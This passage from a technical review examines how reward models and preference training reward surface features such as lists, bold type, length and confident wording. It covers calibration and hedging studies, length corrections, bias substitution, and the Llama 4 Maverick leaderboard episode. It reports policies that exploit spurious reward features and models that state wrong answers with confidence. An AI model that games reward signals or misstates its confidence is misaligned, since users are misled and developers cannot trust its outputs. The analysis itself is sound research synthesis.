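There were 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% is at most about 500. So few were enough because the reward model had no other examples of the format, and the added pairs were consistent with each other. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not add pairs that favoured emojis.

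Ordinary data can have an even larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without adding or removing pairs, it preferred lists in 92.5% of the tests and bold type in 89.0%. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback data, and it favours both formats. Given the same answer with and without bold type, GPT-4 preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain one in 1%. It preferred the version with a list in 44.5% of pairs and the one without in 2.5%. The remaining pairs were ties.

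Several rounds of DPO with a reward model biased towards lists and bold type raised the share of the policy's answers containing lists from 27% to 56%, and the share containing bold type from 0.4% to 27%. Accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 76.9% to 80.5%, and the score on a programming test stayed at about 63%. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose much more, from 10% to 33%, but GPT-4 was the judge, so formatting may account for part of that gain. A policy from an earlier project, trained from the same starting model without the added pairs, used lists in 49% of its answers and bold type in 42%.

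The experiments with headings suggest that formatting often helps readers, so an unbiased reward model may prefer the formatted version more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume a rate of about 50%, which would be right if formatting never helped. A higher rate is a bias only when the reward model favours a list that doesn't help, or lets the list outweigh a difference in content.

One of their examples comes close to the second case. A user asked what the last word spoken at the end of the world would be, and who would say it. GPT-4 preferred an answer that drew on religion and literature to one that imagined five scenarios. After the researchers turned the five scenarios into a numbered list with bold titles, GPT-4 preferred the list, even though, as printed in the paper, it omits the original sentence identifying who says "Oops", the last word in the first scenario. The omission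 is easy to notice because the other four items each name a speaker.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote between two answers. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 there (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different model to the public, and users soon noticed that it lacked the ranked version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

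LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, said on 8 April that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (also quoted by Willison). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, changed its policies and promised to add the released version to the ranking. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge the model was a chat-optimized version, one of several it was trying out. It also notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. By 11 April the released version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025).

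The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers in the published comparisons as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Style alone may not explain the model's second place, because the two versions were different models and the customization may also have changed what the answers said. Emojis are a doubtful explanation because Zhang and colleagues found, in data that included earlier votes from Chatbot Arena, that people did not share GPT-4's preference for them.

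The case shows that a developer can tune a model to win these votes, and that the resulting rank may be a poor guide to the model that users receive. It doesn't show whether the voters were wrong, since some may have enjoyed a chattier assistant and would still choose it after a careful second reading. To isolate the effect of layout, LMArena could have rewritten the experimental version's answers as plain paragraphs and asked new visitors to vote. Leaderboards can also adjust their scores for style statistically, which takes less work but depends on more assumptions.

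### A repair procedure and a message of condolence

The order of the steps matters in the brake procedure because someone who starts with step 2 might replace a set of pads when the rotor only needed cleaning. The numbers also help the cyclist keep their place, which matters more in a long procedure than in a 50-word answer. Answer A has only one instruction, so a heading and a one-item list would make it look more substantial without making it easier to follow.

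Suppose a user writes, "My colleague's father has died. Please write a short message I can send her." A good reply might be: "I was so sorry to hear about your father. I remember how happily you talked about your Sunday walks with him. I'm thinking of you, and I can cover your Thursday shifts for as long as you need."

Putting the same sentences under bullet points labelled "Sympathy", "Shared memory" and "Offer of help" wouldn't help the colleague, because she has no steps to follow and nothing to look up. It would probably hurt, because the message would look like a completed form when she needs to feel that someone has thought about her. Tests of recall or search time wouldn't detect this harm, because she could remember all three points and still find the message cold.

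The subject of a request doesn't determine whether a list is suitable. If the user had asked what to mention in a condolence message, the same three labels would make a useful checklist, because the user would read them as instructions.

A reward model can favor the bulleted message even if every rater would reject it. Raters chose structured answers 65.5% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a lead of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. Suppose a reward model gives structure that bonus whatever the request, and otherwise scores the two messages equally. Training the policy with β = 0.5 would then multiply the odds of the bulleted message by about 3.6, and with β = 0.1 by about 600. To learn the exception, the reward model would need enough pairs in which raters chose a personal message in plain prose over a structured one.

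## When hedged answers are better

Hedging means marking a claim as uncertain, with a word like "probably", a phrase like "I'm not sure, but I think", or a number like "70% likely". Like length and layout, it is a surface feature, but a good answer sometimes needs it. Answer A, the short brake answer, begins "Squealing usually means there is dirt or oil on the rotor". The word "usually" is a hedge, because it allows that the cause may be something else. If cleaning the rotor stops the noise 70% of the time, changing "usually" to "always" makes A less accurate, although its length and advice stay the same.

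### Hedges that track the chance of error

A model is calibrated if its claims are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Of the claims it makes with 70% confidence, 70% should be right:

P(claim is right | stated confidence = c) = c, for every level of confidence c that the model uses.

Calibration alone doesn't make hedges useful. Suppose half of a model's claims are 95% likely to be right and the other half 45%. If the model attached "70% likely" to every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its claims are right overall. But the user couldn't tell the 95% claims from the 45% ones. To be useful, hedges have to appear more often on the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

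Verbal hedges are harder to check because "probably" doesn't stand for a fixed number. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) finds that language models don't use such phrases consistently. If we rank a model's phrases by the confidence they signal, the order changes from one dataset to the next.

An answer can also contain several claims that need different hedges. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model to insert a marker in its reasoning when it is unsure, and sorts the results by whether the answer was right and whether the marker appeared. In the example of a right answer with no marker, the model correctly names tellurium as the element with the symbol Te, but wrongly says it was discovered in copper ore from the Ural Mountains rather than gold ore from Transylvania. A test that scores only the final answer counts this response as a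 success despite the error.

### What a hedge is worth to someone who acts on it

Take the model with the strong and weak halves again. Suppose that acting on a right claim gains the user 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 3, and not acting gives 0. If a claim has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3.

That is 0.80 for a claim from the strong half and −1.20 for one from the weak half.

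| Where the model hedges | What the user does | Average over all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Acts on everything | (0.80 − 1.20) / 2 = −0.20 |
| On the weak half only | Acts on the unhedged half | 0.80 / 2 = 0.40 |
| Everywhere | Acts on nothing | 0 |

If the model hedges every claim, the user can't tell which ones are weak. Acting on all of them would still average −0.20, so the user does best not to act on any. A user who knew the model's record would also not act if the model hedged nothing, because hedging every claim and hedging none give the user the same information. The two have different values in the table only because of the assumption that people act on unhedged claims.

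Acting on a claim is worthwhile when 4p − 3 is above 0, so a claim needs a hedge if p, its chance of being right, is below 75%. In general, the threshold is loss / (gain + loss). If acting on a wrong claim lost the user only 0.5 points, the threshold would be about 33%, and hedging the weak half would only discourage the user from acting on claims worth acting on. If acting on a wrong claim about brake pads lost the user 99 points, even a claim with a 98% chance of being right would need a warning.

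Models may do the opposite of what this formula recommends. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that language models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

### How people read a hedge

People treat a plain statement as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on nearly 90% of both the answers that expressed certainty and the plain ones, but on only about 10% of the hedged ones.

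In a second version, participants saw whole answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking up the answer themselves scored 0. When every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong, participants made the better choice 97% of the time.

Another group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Their accuracy was 76% in the unreliable rounds and only 86% later, when the agent's phrases were reliable again. A third group saw five hedged but correct answers. Their accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. In this game, overconfidence did more lasting damage than excessive caution. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably raised all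 these figures.

The effect of a hedge also depends on how common hedges are. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual people a similar task and found that they were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more, so a reader may take "I think" as ordinary politeness. A model that hedged everything in English could teach its users to ignore hedges in the same way.

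Users don't necessarily dislike hedges. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

### What raters reward

Raters of preference data don't usually act on the answers, and they often don't know which claims are wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how tone affects raters' judgment. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

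| Tone | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders by the number of errors they found. Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, while the researchers found the most in them. The cautious outputs may have had fewer real errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' figures are rough, since they checked 300 outputs across five kinds of instruction, or about 60 for each. Even so, the crowdworkers missed far more of the errors when the tone was assertive.

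Assertive outputs also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality as other raters judged them. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, because a good answer may sound more assertive.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same tendency in four preference datasets. Hedging phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters were not rewarding confident wording. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty.

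Correctness could be a confounder in these counts. If writers hedge when they are unsure, hedged answers will be wrong more often, and a rater who cares only about correctness will reject more of them. In the researchers' own test of nine language models on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confident ones 53%. Chen and colleagues also found that cautious phrases had almost no effect on ratings in PRISM, whereas a general bias would suggest a larger effect.

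### What reward models do with the same claim

Tests of reward models can avoid this problem by changing only the hedge. Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model to score responses to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a plain statement with the average score would beat an average hedged one 99.7% of the time.

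Newer reward models do much the same. *One Bias After Another* sets out how a reward model that can answer a question should rank four responses: a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. To create the hedged versions, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer. They tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard leaderboard. These are the leading model's results on four sets of questions:

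| How often the leading reward model preferred | School mathematics | MMLU (57 subjects) | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong answer | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| A hedged right answer to a plain wrong answer | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% |

An ideal reward model would score close to 100% in both rows. On three of the four sets, this model usually preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged right one. Its preference for plain answers depended little on whether it could answer the question correctly. On MMLU, it preferred the plain version of a right answer on 99.7% of the questions it could rank correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong.

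Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across all five reward models. The model that Zhou and colleagues had tested had the smallest drop, 9.4 points, but it was close to guessing on these questions and had little accuracy to lose. The one exception to the pattern was a reward model from AllenAI, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. The tests used one strong hedge at the start of a short answer, so they don't show how reward models treat a word like "usually" in the middle of a sentence.

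Numerical confidence scores have the same effect as phrases. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attached a confidence score from 0 to 10 to otherwise identical answers. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence version, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

### Whether preference training makes models overconfident

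A policy trained on such scores should learn to hedge less. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models produced more hedges than expressions of certainty before RLHF, and the reverse afterwards. Correcting for other features can add to the problem. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, the policy expressed more confidence.

Leng and colleagues report that RLHF also worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. They measure expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. After ordinary RLHF, one of their two policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, had a lower error than before in 9 of 12 tests.

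Higher accuracy explains much of this. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its calibration error fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives about 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. Its average confidence was close to 100% both times, so the calibration error fell because the model got more answers right.

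They also propose two remedies. One trains the reward model to give a higher score to high confidence on chosen answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. This treats the label as a record of which answer was right, so a rater who chose the dangerous brake answer would teach the reward model to favour confidence in it. The other adjusts the reward during training:

reward = u + 2 × (u − average) × (s − 0.5).

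Here u is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 0.9 adds 0.8 points if u is 1 above average and deducts 0.8 if u is 1 below. But the adjustment is linear in s, so it is always largest at s = 0 or s = 1. A policy that expected an above-average score would do best to state complete confidence, even if it had a 30% chance of being wrong.

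On a test of common-sense questions, these remedies cut the Llama model's calibration error from 17.3 points to 12.1 and 4.6, but did not make its confidence more informative. After ordinary RLHF, a randomly chosen right answer had a 58% chance of carrying higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means no information. With the remedies, the figures were 56% and 58%. The model had mostly learned to sound less sure of everything, which is close to writing "70% likely" on every claim. On school mathematics, the chance rose slightly, from 52% to 55% and 56%.

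More recent models still express wrong answers confidently. Rathi and colleagues asked three models to express their confidence while answering the same multiple-choice questions in five languages. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly confident answers, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Its error rate across all its English answers was about 19%, so its strongly confident phrases carried some information. Two Llama 3.1 models were wrong in 39% and 49% of their strongly confident answers and were no more accurate when they sounded confident than when they hedged. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

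Preference labels may not be the only cause. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also looks for biases in the text models learn from before they are trained on any labels. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning that improved the calibration of hedges through further training, so the problem is at least partly correctable.

### Why one comparison rarely reveals calibration

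A claim made with 70% confidence turns out either right or wrong, and neither result shows whether 70% was the correct figure, because calibration is a property of many answers. A developer would need about 80 claims made at 70% confidence to estimate the model's accuracy at that level to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, while a rater sees only two answers.

Suppose two answers make the same claim, one plainly and one with a hedge. A rater who can't check the claim can judge only by tone, and the plain version sounds more knowledgeable. A rater who does check it will prefer the plain version if the claim is right and the hedged version if it is wrong. Even the second rater's preferences, which seem fair, can produce the wrong lesson.

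If the claim has a 70% chance of being right, the plain version wins 70% of these comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores it log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the hedged version. But with the payoffs from the earlier example, a user who acts on the plain version loses 0.20 points on average, and the hedge prevents that loss. The label records which answer was better, but not that a wrong plain answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains. The same conflict arises for any claim with a 50% to 75% chance of being right, even if every rater is careful and fully informed.

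Scores that reflect the consequences would avoid this. A developer could give a plain right answer 1 point, any hedged answer 0, and a plain wrong answer −3. If a plain answer had probability p of being right, its average score would be 4p − 3, so a policy that estimated p accurately would score highest on average by hedging when p is below 75% and answering plainly otherwise. This works only if someone can check the claims, and many requests have no answer that a developer can look up.

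Preference labels may reward extra length that adds no quality, but they may penalize hedges that a good answer needs. Treating the hedged and plain versions of every claim as ties would remove that penalty, but it would also teach the reward model that hedges never matter. The policy would then have no reason to hedge its weak claims.

Hedging also differs from padding in that a careful reader can identify padding from the text alone, but can't judge a hedge without knowing how likely the model was to be right. If the question is what the capital of Mauritania is, "I think it's Nouakchott" is a good answer from a model with a 45% chance of being right, but needlessly hedged from one with a 95% chance. A reward model given the same words in both cases can't score them differently unless it has other evidence of how likely the policy was to be right.

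### Refusals and stock disclaimers

A refusal makes no claim, so it can't be calibrated. In the earlier example, refusing every question has a value of 0, the same as hedging on every question, while well-placed hedges would have given the user 0.40 points. Refusing a harmful request can still be right for other reasons.

Stock disclaimers, such as a reminder to consult a professional, resemble uniform hedges in that readers can't use them to tell which answers are doubtful if they follow every answer. In an example from Hosking and colleagues, someone asks how to make sloe gin. Llama 2's ordinary answer gave no recipe, and warned that making the gin might be illegal and that some recipes could contain toxic ingredients. When told to sound authoritative, the model began a recipe but still advised consulting a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. Neither warning helps the user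 judge whether the recipe's quantities are right.

Raters penalize answers that refuse reasonable requests, and with good reason. In Hosking et al., these refusals lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual mistakes did. Raters in PRISM also penalized refusals and disclaimers about being an AI.

Researchers who count all cautious language together can mistake a dislike of refusals for a dislike of hedging. A search for "I'm not sure" may find both tentative claims and refusals to make a claim. Hedging and refusals also tend to rise together. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, the share of reasonable requests that the models refused rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers excluded refusals before comparing factual errors. A developer who wants better hedging would need to exclude them from training data too, since simply rewarding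 caution would also reward refusals.

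## Why penalizing a feature can remove real signal

A developer who finds that raters reward long answers too generously can penalize long answers. But an answer can be long because of useful content, padding or both, and a penalty based on word count lowers the score for either. How much harm this does depends on how much useful content and padding each contribute to the link between score and length.

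### A derivation with content and padding

This example is an illustration with invented quantities. Suppose that each answer has an amount of content C and an amount of padding P, measured in the same unit relative to the average answer. C has variance 1, P has variance v, and the two are independent. Then

length = C + P

rater's score = C + bP, with b between 0 and 1.

Quality equals C. Raters give each unit of content full credit and each unit of padding a fraction b of that credit. Before any correction, the correlation between score and quality is 1/√(1 + b²v).

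A common correction fits a straight line that predicts the score from length, then subtracts the prediction. The slope of the line is the covariance of score and length divided by the variance of length:

g = (1 + bv) / (1 + v).

In the numerator, the 1 comes from content and the bv from padding. Subtracting g × length leaves

corrected score = (1 − g)C + (b − g)P = [(1 − b) / (1 + v)] × (vC − P).

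The factor in square brackets rescales every score equally, so it doesn't affect correlations. The correlation with quality is now √(v / (1 + v)), which is higher than before only if bv is greater than 1. The correction therefore helps only if padding accounts for more of the link between score and length than content does.

| With b = 0.3 | Correlation with quality before | Correlation after | Deduction per unit of length (g) |
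|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| v = 9 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

The right deduction in this example is b, or 0.3, because it exactly cancels the credit for padding and leaves a score proportional to C. The fitted slope is always larger than b, by (1 − b)/(1 + v), because longer answers also contain more content. The excess is small when v = 9, but when v = 1 it is large enough that a unit of padding lowers the score by 0.35 points, as much as a unit of content raises it. An answer that added 30 words of useful advice and 40 words of padding to A would then score below A. Some penalty for padding would be fair if quality included the reader's time, but the size of this penalty depends on how much padding varies in the dataset, not on how long it takes to read.

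The example also shows why a developer shouldn't aim for a score uncorrelated with length. A perfect score, equal to C, has a correlation of 1/√(1 + v) with length, which is 0.71 when v = 1 and 0.32 when v = 9.

In real data, scores contain noise, content and padding may not be independent, and nobody knows b in advance. A developer can estimate b by padding answers without changing their advice, but can't estimate it from ordinary scores and lengths alone.

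### What different corrections subtract

Corrections differ in what they subtract, and each suits a different question.

| Correction | Question |
|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | What would the policy write if every extra word cost the same? |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | How often would the judge prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the reference answers? |
| Chatbot Arena's style control | How would the votes rank the models if their answers had the same length and formatting? |
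| Fitted curve (FiMi-RM) | Which scores fit the labels best if they must not follow any curve based on length? |
| Probe subtraction | How would a reward model score an answer without one internal signal of wordiness? |

None of these is the question of how good the answer is.

A fixed penalty subtracts λ points for every word or token, and the developer chooses λ. It overcorrects only if λ is too large.

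The two leaderboard corrections estimate the effect of length from the comparisons themselves. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. They then set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate that the other terms predict. Chatbot Arena's style control adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headings, list items and bold phrases. It ranks the models by the strengths estimated with those terms included.

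These adjustments can also remove credit for content. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of pairs comparing B with A and C with A, a regression would attribute about 0.73 points to 30 extra words. For a model that always writes C, the adjustment cuts its lead over A from 1.10 points to 0.37 and its win rate from 75% to 59%, even though the checks alone added 0.69 points, equivalent to a 67% win rate.

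An adjusted leaderboard doesn't directly change any answers, but developers who use it to choose between models still favour the ones it ranks highly. Lamparth and colleagues also cite evidence that the length-controlled win rate still varies with the length of a model's answers, so it isn't a neutral measure of quality.

Zhao and colleagues replace the straight line with a curve. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. It then trains the reward model further with

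loss = ordinary loss + |correlation between the scores and the network's predictions|.

Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the scores change. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on pairs where raters chose the longer answer fell by about 7 points to 73.6%, while accuracy on pairs where they chose the shorter one rose by about 9 points to 65.7%. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%.

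The researchers then used each reward model to relabel preference pairs and trained policies on the new labels with DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with the starting model's.

| Reward model that supplied the labels | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.7% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed length penalty | 62.9% | 57.7% | 227 |
| FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 62.2% | 174 |

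The unadjusted win rate is the more persuasive result because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so shorter answers that win more often are probably better. The ordinary reward model seems to have been rewarding a lot of padding. However, the researchers don't report uncertainty estimates, and they question whether zero correlation with length is the right target. In the derivation, zero correlation is too strict whenever content adds any length.

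### Removing one direction from a reward model

*One Bias After Another* (March 2026) removes information from inside the reward model instead of adjusting its score afterwards. Just before a reward model computes a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a list of numbers, h. The method has three steps:

1. Collect pairs of correct answers to the same questions, one concise and one wordy.
2. Average h over the wordy answers and over the concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a probe.
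3. Before scoring any new answer, replace h with h − (p·h)p, which has no component in that direction.

The pairs came from school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then expanded the correct answer (to 477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or wordy. None of the five reward models did. The oldest was at chance when the correct answer was concise but often preferred it when it was wordy. Several newer ones chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy.

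The newer models' developers curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* describes the result as a length bias in the opposite direction, so the curation overcorrected. Removing the probe direction narrowed the gap in both the old and new models without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

Both versions of each answer in this dataset are correct, so the probe is less likely to mix length with correctness than a regression on ordinary answers is. The probe can still reflect useful explanation as well as length, since a solution that grows from 171 to 477 words may also become easier to follow.

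The same technique works for hedging, with a probe made from answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure". Once that direction was removed, each reward model tended to prefer the plain version when it could rank the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedged version when it couldn't, so the correction preserved some useful information about uncertainty. The technique worked less well on sycophancy and on reward models' preferences for the style of particular language models, which the researchers think involve more than one simple direction.

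### A precedent in classification

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that avoiding an unreliable feature can lower accuracy in a way that more data won't fix. In their mathematical example, a classifier has one strong feature that is hard to alter and many weak ones that are easy to alter.

Suppose one strong feature is right 95% of the time and 10,000 independent weak features are each right about 51.2% of the time. The average of the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, but an adversary who shifts each of them slightly can make that average predict the wrong class. A classifier that must withstand such shifts has to rely on the strong feature, so its accuracy is limited to 95%, however much training data it has.

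Length is similar in that it carries some information about quality, but a policy can easily change it by padding. A reward model that ignores length is harder to exploit but uses less information about quality. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model's scores train the policy, which changes the answers the reward model scores next, while the classifier's predictions don't train another model.

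Lamparth and colleagues also mention a closer precedent for probe subtraction, a 2019 image-recognition method called HEX. It builds a representation of an image's texture and projects that representation out of the classifier's input. Its developers reported that the representation also contained information about what the image showed, so projecting it out removed that information too and lowered accuracy.

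### Overcorrection and substitution

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the corrected scores. They check for changes in the average true reward and in the average of any other spurious feature. For example, a correction for length might make the policy more confident in tone.

| Change in true reward | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
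|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op (nothing achieved) | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In bias substitution, the policy stops exploiting one feature and starts exploiting another, without any gain in quality. "Overcorrection" has a narrower meaning in this table than elsewhere, where it covers any correction that lowers answer quality, including harmful substitution. Lamparth and colleagues add a further category, audit-distribution sensitivity, for corrections whose outcome depends on which prompts and answers the developer used to estimate them.

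A penalty can overcorrect for two reasons. It may be too large, in which case a smaller one would work. Or the developer may have penalized a feature that carries real information about quality, and then a smaller penalty generally won't fix the problem.

Only features that are spurious under Definition 3.3 count towards substitution. If expressed confidence is partly informative, a rise in it doesn't count, so the taxonomy will tend to miss some cases. The taxonomy also tracks only averages, so a policy that became much more confident on half its answers and much less confident on the other half would appear unchanged.

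### Why a fixed test set cannot separate the outcomes

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, such as RewardBench or RM-Bench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

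The proof keeps the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test set the same, and varies only the starting policy. Every test score therefore stays the same, but the outcome can change because the starting policy determines which features occur together in its answers.

In the brake example, one starting policy writes either answer A or C, and another writes either A or B. A length bonus makes the first write C more often and the second write B more often. Removing the same bonus from both therefore makes the first policy's answers worse on average and the second policy's answers better.

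The proof itself uses normally distributed features. A small version with invented numbers shows how all four outcomes can arise. Suppose

score = length + confidence + quality,

where each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the starting policy, and β = 1. True reward is quality alone. For normally distributed features, the best policy's average for each feature is the sum of its covariances with the three features in the score. Removing length from the score therefore lowers a feature's average by its correlation with length.

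| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |

Length is spurious in this example, and the correction removes exactly the credit that length should not have had. Quality still falls in the last two rows because the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, and the length bonus had been steering the policy towards them.

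Many test metrics also don't detect changes of scale. If a correction halves every score, the ranking of answers and the accuracy stay the same. But the policy depends on score/β, so halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. At β = 0.5, halving a lead of 1 point reduces its effect on the odds from a factor of about 7 to 2.7. In the derivation with v = 1, the correction reduces the credit for a unit of content from 1 to 0.35, so the policy would also gain less from adding content.

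A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true reward and the other spurious features in both policies' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful as a checklist, but true reward is usually the hardest thing to measure.

The first theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. In practice, tests on fixed sets have some predictive value. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and used each to select answers or train a policy. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for selection and 0.61 for training. Developers can use such tests to screen out poor reward models, but a good test result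 doesn't show that a particular correction worked.

### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading reward model and an explicit charge for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They used GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback, set λ to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies for each value with different random seeds. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA, where the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

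| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

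The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points and confidence became less informative. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the damage. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to confirm with four seeds.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful bias substitution. They treat accuracy on TriviaQA as the true reward and expressed confidence as a spurious feature. In their explanation, reward models penalize hedges and a length penalty discourages them further, so the policy shifts toward confident claims.

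Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher stated confidence for the other 4. Confident wording could explain the 4 points, but not the drop in accuracy. Lack of space doesn't explain the drop well either, because the answer to a trivia question is usually short.

The evidence for substitution is therefore weaker than the evidence for harm. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave more credit for confidence in the new policies' answers. They also did not measure refusals, though they think a rise in them is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment covers one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts, and a single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers. Results varied a lot between seeds, and the 95% interval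 for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

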